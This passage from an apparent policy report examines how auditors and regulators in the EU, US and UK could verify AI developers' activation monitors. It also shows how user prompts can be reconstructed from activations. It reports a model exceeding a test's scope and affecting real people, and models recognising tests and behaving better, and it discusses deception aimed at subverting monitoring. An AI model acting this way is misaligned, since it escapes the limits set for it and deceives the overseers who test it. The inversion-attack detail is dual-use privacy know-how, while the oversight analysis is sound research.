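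In October, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six of them now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can still require some redactions but has given up the power to veto METR's conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). This is an improvement because when a company can veto a review, the public may never learn that an unfavourable one existed, and the reviews that are published could give too good an impression.

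Redaction can still leave readers with little evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore tell which conclusions depend on trusting METR.

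An audit of a monitor should need fewer redactions, because the share of traffic covered, the number of alerts, and the time staff took to respond wouldn't help a competitor build a better model. A contract could list which figures the auditor may publish, whatever they turn out to be.

### Whether an auditor should run the monitor

An auditor who ran the monitor would know that it was on and could count the alerts directly. The auditor could also observe the service continuously, whereas an audit every six months reveals little about the weeks in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends combining periodic reviews with automated checks of things that change quickly.

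An auditor that runs a monitor soon has to judge its own work. If the monitor missed an attack, the auditor would have to report its own failure, and might prefer to blame the developer. The auditor would also have to read customers' conversations to tell true alerts from false ones, which would give another organisation access to private text. If the monitor interrupts answers, the auditor would also become responsible for the service's speed and outages.

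A better division of work would leave the monitor with the developer and let the auditor test it without warning. The auditor could open ordinary customer accounts, send harmful test sessions at random times, and later ask for the alert records. The developer would have to agree to this in advance without knowing the accounts or the dates. If 90 of 100 test sessions produced an alert, the auditor could estimate that the monitor catches between about 83% and 94% of attacks of that kind. The records would also show how long staff took to review the alerts and what they did about them.

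Planted sessions test coverage, detection and action together on the live service, so the developer can't swap in a better probe for the test. But the auditor can only plant attacks it has thought of, and the developer's staff may learn to recognise its accounts. Repeatable tests also need people who know how to write them. Commenting on Anthropic's new arrangement, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

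### Security objections and remedies

Developers object that each outsider with deep access is another person who could leak the model or whose account an intruder could steal. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) take this objection seriously but don't consider it a reason to refuse access. They wrote the report for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in the subject, supported the project, and some participants came from AI companies.

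The report sorts the dangers into seven categories and rates each category for six types of access, which range from sending queries to using model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. It proposes technical, procedural and contractual controls and assigns responsibility for them to the developer, the evaluator or both. The controls follow familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

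For an audit of an activation monitor, the seven categories and those principles suggest controls like these:

| Risk | How an audit could cause it | A possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An auditor copies the weights | The weights stay on the developer's machines |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains an imitation on large numbers of outputs or activations | The interface limits queries and returns scores instead of activations |
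| Model manipulation | An auditor alters the model or the probe | The auditor works on a separate copy |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Attackers obtain the probe and practise against it | The auditor reports missed attacks privately |
| Accidental exposure | A draft report reveals a threshold or a customer's conversation | The developer removes personal data and checks drafts for secrets |
| Credential compromise | An intruder steals an auditor's login | Each login opens only the systems needed for the audit |
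| Access persistence | An account stays open after the audit | Access expires automatically |

Some of these controls would weaken the audit. If the developer removes personal data from the logs, it could also remove embarrassing cases. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a random sample of the logs before the developer edits them. An auditor who works on a separate copy of the model can't be sure that customers get the same model, though comparing the copy's scores with scores from the live service reduces the uncertainty.

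Hurel and colleagues warn that developers now restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. Much of a monitoring audit can avoid this conflict because it doesn't require the most dangerous access. An auditor can measure recall from the probe's scores on labelled examples, and can check coverage from code, settings and session counts without reading any conversations. Full access to the weights becomes important when the auditor searches for attacks that the probe misses, but the auditor can do this on the developer's premises. If the auditor's test questions are also secret, the two sides need a way to keep their secrets from each other. Google has tried this in a double-blind pilot with a Gemini model.

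## What regulators may demand to see

Unlike an auditor, a regulator can sometimes require access without the developer's agreement. The European Union can demand access to a model's internals and fine a company that refuses. The US federal government and the UK have tested unreleased models, but only with the companies' consent.

### The AI Act's powers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models such as Gemini, Claude and the GPT series. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. The Act calls a developer a "provider" and anyone who uses an AI system professionally a "deployer", so a bank whose staff use Claude is a deployer even if it offers the model to nobody else. The powers described here apply to providers.

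Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires a provider to draw up, and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies, according to the legal text reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. For an activation monitor, this could include the probe's test results, a list of the products it covers and the number of alerts it raised last month. A company that runs a monitor should have all of these on file, and handing them over wouldn't expose anyone's conversations.

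The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either to check whether a provider complies when the documents weren't sufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Office's request for access must state the legal basis, reasons, deadline and fines for failing to provide it. Before making a request, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards, which would be a natural time to ask about monitors.

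Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments, such as extending its probe to a product that lacked one, the Commission can make them binding. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

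*Article 92* has applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it helps to enforce. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act but not the wording of this article. The detailed rules for using the Article 92 power are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, eight days after the article began to apply.

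### Whether "access" includes activations

Article 92 mentions only APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The implementing regulation specifies that the Commission may ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have.

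The regulation doesn't mention activations or define "system state". Activations fit the phrase well, because they are the model's state while someone interacts with it. A company might argue for a narrower meaning, such as an agent's settings and stored memory. Even if it won, the Commission could compute the activations itself if it had the weights, or read them from the servers' memory if it had access to the hosting infrastructure.

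The Commission's power to demand the probe is less clear. Article 92 gives it access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a company could argue that a probe is a separate program that reads the model. The Commission could reply that the Act obliges developers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and that it can't judge whether they have done so without testing the safeguards. Employee-level access would also normally include the tools staff use to check alerts. The Commission probably has the better argument, though a court might disagree.

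Developers may be unable to give regulators access to models that run on other companies' clouds. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic can't open them to the Commission. The regulation requires providers to remove constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, which might push them to negotiate cloud contracts that give regulators access. Without that access, the Commission could examine a copy of the model on the developer's own machines but would have to rely on AWS to describe what runs on Bedrock.

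The Commission may also require a provider to turn off any logging that would record the evaluation, to the extent needed to protect it. This is sensible, because a company that could read the test questions could refit its probe to them. But monitors also produce logs, so to test a probe, the AI Office would have to leave it on, receive the scores and keep the company from seeing them, which would take some engineering.

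Another provision covers information that companies share through an API in real time or close to it, and lets the Commission set the method and duration. It doesn't create a new power to demand such information, but it would suit a continuous feed of alert counts, which the AI Office could use to tell whether a monitor stayed on between evaluations.

The Commission chooses any outside experts, so companies don't pick their own auditors. When judging independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. Most people who have tested frontier models have worked with the companies that make them, so a strict reading of these criteria would exclude many of the best candidates.

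### The Code of Practice and its access levels

The Act contains few technical details. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply, supplies some. According to Charnock and colleagues, Measure 3.5 of the Code covers monitoring after release. Signatories must give outside evaluators access to the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards and to the model's chains of thought. Elsewhere the Code requires tests of how well safeguards withstand attack, and treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations.

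"Monitoring" here means continuing to study a model and its effects after release, which doesn't necessarily involve screening every session. A company could probably satisfy Measure 3.5 without an activation monitor. Evaluators can use a version of the model without safeguards to learn what a monitor has to stop, but they can't use it to test whether the monitor works.

The Code requires "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each:

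| Level | Standard in the Code | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Inputs and outputs, chains of thought, versions without safeguards, a switch for the safety classifiers | A minor update |
| AL2 | State of the art | All of AL1, plus token probabilities, fine-tuning and the classifiers' responses | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | More innovative | All of AL2, plus full access to activations and classifiers, and the alert thresholds | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

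Suppose an evaluator has 200 requests for help with attacking a power grid. With AL1 access, the evaluator gets 160 useful answers with the classifiers off and 12 with them on. The safeguards stopped 148 of the 160 useful answers, or 92.5%. If the company uses both a probe and a text classifier, the evaluator can't tell how much the probe contributed.

With AL2 access, the evaluator could see each classifier's response and might find that the probe flagged only 90 of the 148. With AL3 access, they could read the activations for the 12 requests that got through and check how close each one came to the threshold. They could also fit their own probe and compare it with the company's on fresh examples to see whether the company could have done better.

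Charnock and colleagues' general description of grey-box access includes some activations, but their AL2 package does not. On this reading, a company can meet the state of the art without showing evaluators any activations. The Code allows companies to provide activations to help evaluators bring out a model's hidden abilities. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had piloted white-box access to a closed model.

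Even AL1 would fill some gaps in what companies publish, because it includes performance figures for the safety filters and a description of how they work. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 today. Outside testers have sometimes had less time than AL1 calls for. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These levels are the researchers' interpretation of the Code, and the Commission could read it differently. They also apply only to evaluators working under the Code. In its own evaluations, the Commission can ask for at least as much as AL3.

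### Voluntary reviews in the United States

The US government can examine frontier models before release if their developers agree. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) divides it into three parts: the security of federal systems and critical infrastructure, the voluntary examination of frontier models before release, and the prosecution of crimes committed with AI. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the final version gives the government 30 days for a review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

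The order mainly addresses what models can do to computer systems. CIO Dive describes the review as a way to help government agencies and infrastructure companies prepare for new capabilities. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that "trusted partners" may also get early access to the models. A power company could use a new model to find and fix its own weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. None of this requires the government to know how the developer will monitor the model after release.

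The White House showed companies the detailed framework on August 4 but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret in September, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers monitoring. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) writes that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

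The framework's scope is known only from people familiar with it. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that it covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and exempts American open-weight models, though the government could review those later if they make a breakthrough. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also report the exemption.

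The exemption makes some sense if the aim is to learn early about the most dangerous capabilities, since the best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. It makes less sense for monitoring, because the developer of a closed model can add or refit a probe after release, while a review before release is the last chance to influence every copy of an open model.

Much of the government's expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under voluntary agreements, CAISI tests unreleased models for risks from cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). CPO Magazine lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among the companies with agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given CAISI and AISI details of their safeguards, including classifier scores and known vulnerabilities,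 according to Charnock and colleagues. With such scores, CAISI could in principle check a monitor if a company allowed it.

An expert quoted by CPO Magazine thinks the order "expands the national-security audience, not the legal authority". Companies may still feel they have little choice. Xinhua reports that some industry representatives consider it risky to release a model without a review. The government is also a large customer, and it showed how it might treat a company that displeased it when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. But this pressure depends on current politics, and a company can't know in advance what it will have to disclose.

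### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose some information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

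The incidents a developer must report include a model deceiving it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state would learn more about a monitor from such a report than from any general description in a published framework. But the company has to notice the deception first, and a company with poor monitoring may not.

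New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Neither state requires a developer to disclose whether its monitors read text or activations, what their recall is or how many alerts they raise. A developer could comply with a few paragraphs about "automated monitoring". These rules may not last. In June, Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

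### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK has given AISI no legal right to demand access to a model. The institute tests leading systems before and after release in partnership with their developers, according to the UK government. It doesn't appear to want to be a regulator. It writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but wants to help develop best practice that could later become formal standards.

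Companies have still given AISI more access than most outsiders get. For one test, Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

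AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its work, with tighter controls on internet access, a review of its test design, and real-time monitoring of each run, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The EU's much broader powers raise similar risks. A regulator with employee-level access to a model could lose control of it or have its weights stolen, so it would need monitors for its own tests.

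Under the voluntary approach, companies may speak more freely to a partner than to an authority that could fine them, and AISI's staff can work on new methods with the engineers who will use them. But a company can withdraw or narrow its cooperation at any time. A voluntary arrangement is least likely to work with a company that has something to hide, which is where a legal right of access would matter most.

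AISI has also studied whether monitoring will keep working. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine five sources of evidence about AI systems: their behaviour, their written reasoning, their internal activations and circuits, their memory, and training that makes them more honest. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode without intervention, and recommended that developers track and report changes in these properties and invest in newer techniques as fallbacks.

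AISI then measured some of the changes in models it tested before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The paper focuses on the common practice of using one language model to read another's actions and reasoning. If that practice becomes less reliable, activation monitors become more valuable, but the May report lists activations among the sources that could also degrade.

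AISI currently learns about these changes from models that companies choose to submit. It recommends that developers report them, and a regulator could make this mandatory. Before each release, a developer would then have to disclose how much worse its monitors had become since the previous model, as OpenAI did voluntarily for Astra's written reasoning.

### Models that suspect a test

All these governments rely heavily on testing models before release. These tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better as a result. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), frontier models have become better at recognising tests as their general capabilities have grown, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is a prominent example.

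A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never misbehaves when it does. If it suspects a test in a share q of runs, evaluators will observe misbehaviour at a rate of

(1 − q) r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions in which it doesn't suspect a test (r = 1%), and never in the others. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 test runs would produce about ten cases of misbehaviour. If it suspected a test in 95% of runs (q = 95%), only 50 runs would be unsuspecting, and evaluators would have about a 60% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. They might reasonably conclude that the model was safe, although it would misbehave about 10,000 times in a million unsuspecting sessions.

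This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does, and it may have behaved well anyway. Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2 for evidence of an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from automated behavioural audits, and a judge model scored how strongly the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a particular choice. The connection was strong enough to count in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema, who objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in direction or size.

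A regulator limited to inputs and outputs couldn't have produced the 43% figure, because some of a model's awareness of being tested may never appear in its text. This is a good argument for using the EU's power to inspect a model's internals. A regulator could also look for a direction in the activations associated with suspecting a test, weaken it and see whether the model behaved worse. The implementing regulation's phrase "inspect and modify" seems to allow both.

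The other remedy is to monitor models in deployment, where the tasks are real and there are fewer signs of a test. A monitor that runs all the time also covers far more behaviour than tests do. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 sessions, 1,000 test runs will probably miss it, but a service with a million sessions a day will produce about ten cases daily for the monitor to find.

Live monitoring also has a legal use. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, a court may need to know what the agent was trying to do and whether its developer could have stopped it. Records from a monitor that was running at the time are better evidence than a test from months earlier.

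But live monitoring can't replace testing, because the harm may already have happened by the time a monitor finds a case. Testing before release is the only chance to prevent irreversible harm. As more models learn to recognise tests, regulators have reason to ask for evidence from both testing and monitoring, and to rely less on a clean test result.

### Setting standards, receiving alerts and running monitors

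A state that wants better oversight of live use could set standards for companies' monitors, receive some of the alerts, or run monitors itself.

Setting standards requires the least information about users. A regulator could keep a secret set of test cases, require monitors to reach a minimum recall on them at a fixed false-positive rate, and retest after each model update. It could also require the monitor to cover every product and set rules for what happens when a probe fails. The regulator would have to revise these standards regularly, because a rule written for today's linear probes might discourage a company from adopting something better. Companies would also design their probes to pass the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the cases.

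Most raw alerts are wrong. In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, a duty to forward every alert to the authorities would overwhelm them and expose about 5,000 innocent sessions a day. Forwarding only the 131 alerts that passed the second monitor would reduce the number of innocent sessions exposed to 50. Forwarding alerts only after human review would reduce it further, but each stage of filtering would also miss some harmful cases.

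A duty to report also gives companies a reason to look less carefully, since a company can't report what it hasn't found. Heavy fines for missed cases could instead lead companies to report everyone they have the slightest doubt about, as banks tend to do with suspicious payments. The state would therefore also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring and a clear threshold for reports. The Tumbler Ridge case shows the need for such a threshold, because OpenAI alone decided what was serious enough to report to the police.

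For most purposes, a regulator could receive totals instead of individual cases. Suppose a company reported 5,090 alerts, 131 escalations and 12 banned accounts each day. A sudden fall to 40 alerts would suggest that the monitor had failed or that someone had raised its threshold, and the regulator could investigate without learning anything about a user. Alerts about misbehaviour by the model itself, such as an attempt to disable its logs, are easier to share because they may reveal little about the person who set the task.

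The state would have the most control if it ran the monitors itself. It would not lose sales over false alarms, and it could see patterns across companies, such as an attacker who moves to a rival service after a ban. But it would need its software on every host's machines and new probes for every model update, so it would still depend heavily on the developers. It would also be able to screen its citizens' conversations.

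### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and politics. A state monitor would screen all of these conversations, and almost all of them would belong to people suspected of nothing. Its errors would also matter more than a company's, because a state can search an innocent person's home, refuse them a visa or arrest them, while a company can close their account. People who knew the state was reading their conversations might stop asking about sensitive subjects.

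A state could also easily change the monitor's purpose. It might install a probe to detect work on biological weapons and later add another to detect people who organise protests, without users noticing. The EU's rule on logging shows how such a change could go unrecorded. Turning off logs is reasonable during a short evaluation, but a state with permanent access and no logs would leave no evidence of what it had looked for.

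Companies already scan these conversations and the police can obtain them with a warrant, which defenders of state monitoring could cite in its favor. But a warrant normally starts with a suspect and requires a judge's approval before anyone reads private messages, while a state monitor would search everyone to find suspects. Company scanning doesn't settle whether a state should do something similar, because a company can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave.

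The state could design a monitoring system to reveal very little. The monitor could send officials only a score, and they would need a court order to see the conversation or the user's name. An agency separate from the police could run the monitor. These rules would prevent many abuses by a government that respected them, but a later government could repeal or secretly ignore them. Technical limits on what a monitor may look for would offer firmer protection if outsiders could verify them.

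The state could also limit monitoring to its own use of AI. Officials who use a model at work have weaker claims to privacy than people who use one at home, and citizens have a strong interest in knowing that an agency isn't using AI for unlawful surveillance. The danger here is that the state would be too lenient with itself. The US Defense Department, for example, would be monitoring its own conduct after a dispute in which it rejected the limits that one of its suppliers tried to impose. It would be better for an inspector general, a court or a legislature's staff to receive the alerts than the department whose conduct they concern.

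## What activations reveal about users and about the model

Anyone who receives a model's activations may learn what its users wrote and how the developer built it. Experiments on open-weight models have shown that people can often reconstruct the prompt from activations almost word for word. Giving an auditor or regulator activations instead of text to check a monitor may therefore still expose what users wrote, even though people can't read the numbers directly.

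### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token. The exceptions are contrived, such as a model whose designer gave two tokens identical starting numbers. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same activations.

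The SipIt attack recovers a prompt one token at a time. The attacker needs the model's weights and every token's activations at one layer. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker tries candidates for the first token until one produces the observed activations, then moves on to the second. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, so recovering a 20-token prompt this way takes at most a million guesses, compared with about 10⁹⁴ if the whole prompt had to be guessed at once. SipIt needs far fewer than a million because it calculates which candidates are promising. It recovered every token of 100 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

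In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) used a slower method on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Most errors were in common function words, so the words that carried the meaning were usually recovered correctly. The attacker can also detect a failed recovery without seeing the original prompt, because a wrong token produces activations that clearly don't match the ones the attacker has.

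The attacks also work on larger models. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all the text of patients' questions to doctors from fifth-layer activations in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter version, their attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card.

In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) consider attackers such as an outside safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly keeps a copy. Using the model's weights, they recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. The recovery scored 86.88 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens found.

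An auditor without the weights can use their own prompts to train a second model that translates activations into text. Dong and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The translator scored 90.8 on messages about mental health but 60.4 on programming problems, which differed more from its training examples. In *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a classifier to recognise tokens in clinical notes from their activations. It recovered 84.7% of them at layer 4 of LLaMA-2-7B and 81.1% at layer 16, so reading a deeper layer offered little protection.

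| Experiment | Model and layer | Did the attacker have the weights? | Text recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, one layer | Yes | All of 100 prompts of 20 tokens |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | GPT-2, last layer | Yes | 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3, up to 30 billion parameters, layer 5 | Yes | 98% to 100% of tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, middle layer | Yes | F1 of 86.88 on a 4,112-token prompt |
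| Dong and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B, middle layer | No | F1 of 90.8 on mental health, 60.4 on programming |
| Noorbakhsh and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B, layers 4 to 16 | No | 80% to 85% of tokens |

These attacks need every token's activations at one layer, which is also what a typical probe reads. Keeping a model's weights secret isn't a reliable defence, because an auditor with research access to a closed model could collect the examples needed to train a translator. The experiments did not include attacks on Gemini, Claude or GPT-6.

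Recovering a prompt is harder for an attacker who has only one vector for the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last token's activations almost always identify the prompt, but they left finding an efficient way to recover it to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a less exact approach, which trains a network to reconstruct a prompt's meaning from a single vector of 2,048 numbers.

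### Describing activations in ordinary language

Someone who wants to know about a user may not need the exact prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. The researcher inserts the activations into the oracle's prompt and asks an ordinary question, such as what tone the assistant is using. They built oracles for three open-weight models and for Claude Haiku 3.5. Training the smallest took only ten hours on an Nvidia H100 processor.

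One test of the oracle used models that had each learned to assume the user was a particular sex and to deny knowing it. The oracle was better than earlier interpretability tools at revealing which sex a model assumed. An auditor with raw activations could presumably ask the oracle about a real user's sex, health or politics just as easily.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a language model's activations without needing a question as input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to write the descriptions and another to reconstruct the activations from them, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. The descriptions included traits that the language model could infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. In one case, they showed that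 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that a user writing in English was probably a native Russian speaker.

The descriptions can also contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the specifics were false, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured this difference in accuracy. On its scale, 0% means a monitor did no better than it would with a description of some other conversation, and 100% is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the descriptions or the activations scored 58% to 74% at identifying the source conversation. A language model reading the descriptions scored only 12% at telling a true account of the conversation from similar false ones, compared with at least 92% when it read the transcript.

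This result is mixed for privacy. An auditor who reads only descriptions will miss many specifics, but may learn that a conversation was about an illness and misidentify the illness.

### Noise, compression and pooling

A developer could try to disguise activations before sharing them. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on LLaMA-2-7B, using clinical notes. They also measured the damage to the model by its perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token.

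| Change to the activations | Tokens recovered | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 |
| Light random noise | 68.7% | 21.4 |
| Heavy random noise | 26.7% | 4,222 |
| Compression to 256 numbers per token | 82.6% | 26.5 |
| Trained privacy adapters | 51.0% | 60.1 |

Light noise left most of the text recoverable, and heavy noise made the model useless. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern in the smallest Qwen3 model. They recovered 91% of the tokens in medical questions when the noise had a variance of 0.1. Raising the variance to 1 cut recovery to 3% but also ruined the model's answers.

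Compressing each token's activations from 4,096 numbers to 256 barely helped. Reflection's probe for Beam condenses each token's activations to 64 numbers, but a host shouldn't assume these are safe to share either. The privacy adapters, small modules that also shrink the activations, worked better because Noorbakhsh and colleagues trained them against a simulated attacker. The adapters mostly removed rare words, such as place names and flight numbers, and kept common ones, so an attacker who recovers half the tokens learns less than half of the important information.

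In these tests, the model had to continue working from the disguised activations. A monitoring arrangement doesn't have this problem, because the model can use the clean activations while the outsider gets a noisy copy. What matters then is how well the probe works on that copy. If each entry of h receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, a linear probe's score receives noise with standard deviation

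σ √(w₁² + w₂² + …)

In the earlier example with w = (1.5, 0.5, −2), the square root is about 2.55. If σ = 0.5, a true score of 1 would typically become a noisy score between −0.3 and 2.3, so p could range from 0.43 to 0.91. Averaging over many tokens would reduce the error, but would also weaken the signal from a short harmful passage. The developer would have to measure recall again at each noise level.

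A defence that works against one attacker may fail against the next. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found that another kind of adapter cut the success of the attacker it had trained against to about 50%, but a newly trained attacker recovered over 85% of the tokens. A similar problem arose in research on text embeddings, which summarise a whole passage in one vector. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) describes an earlier claim that adding a little noise would stop people from recovering the text. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) then showed that an attacker who first learns to remove the noise can recover much more, scoring 154% higher on a standard measure of overlap with the original wording.

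Pooling, which merges the vectors of several tokens into one, looks more promising. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) combined it with noise, and the attack tested in the paper recovered no meaningful wording. This result covers only one kind of attack and doesn't show how well pooling would work without noise. Google's tests of averaging probes on long prompts suggest that pooling may also harm detection.

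### Sending only scores

Suppose a model has 80 layers and computes 8,000 numbers per token at each, which is close to the dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B. At 2 bytes per number, one token produces 16 kilobytes of activations per layer and 1.28 megabytes in all. The token's text takes up about 4 bytes. For a service with a million sessions a day of 1,000 tokens each, the totals would be:

| What the service stores | Per token | Per day |
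|---|---|---|
| Activations from all layers | 1.28 megabytes | 1.28 petabytes |
| Activations from one layer | 16 kilobytes | 16 terabytes |
| Text | about 4 bytes | about 4 gigabytes |
| One score per token | 4 bytes | 4 gigabytes |
| One score per session | – | 4 megabytes |

Few companies would want to store 1.28 petabytes of activations a day, especially since they could recompute them from the text and the weights. A score for each session is small enough to keep indefinitely and contains far less information about the user.

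A mathematical bound from Noorbakhsh and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much less. If there are N equally likely prompts and the recipient gets I bits of information about which one the user sent, then

chance of exact recovery ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ N

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are N possible 100-token prompts, where log₂ N ≈ 1,561. A 4-byte score carries at most 32 bits, so the chance of recovering the whole prompt from it is at most (32 + 1)/1,561, or about 2%. The true chance would be far smaller if all token sequences were equally likely.

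Real prompts are easier to guess. If an employer suspects that someone pasted a particular document into a chatbot, and has the model and the probe, it can compute the document's score and check whether it matches the recorded score. Rounding the recorded score to a few levels would make a match much weaker evidence.

Sending a score for every token removes much of the protection. Specifying one of 50,000 tokens takes only about 16 bits, and a full-precision score has 32. Someone with the weights and the probe could therefore try a version of SipIt that matches scores instead of activations. None of these experiments tested that, and rounding differences between computers would make it harder. Still, a developer has little reason to take the risk when one score per session is enough.

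The recipient also mustn't be free to choose the probe. A probe with a weight of 1 on the first entry of h and 0 on the rest returns that entry as its score. With 8,000 such probes, one for each entry, an outsider could read the whole vector. An interface that returns only scores therefore needs egress controls, such as a limit on the number of probes and a check on what each one computes.

Withholding activations doesn't keep prompts private if the outsider receives other detailed outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that a model's next-token probabilities also almost always identify the prompt, and cites practical methods for recovering text from them. The AL2 access that Charnock and colleagues propose includes these probabilities. Auditors can receive them for their own test prompts without exposing customers, but probabilities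 from live traffic would need the same protection as the text.

### What outsiders can learn about the model's design

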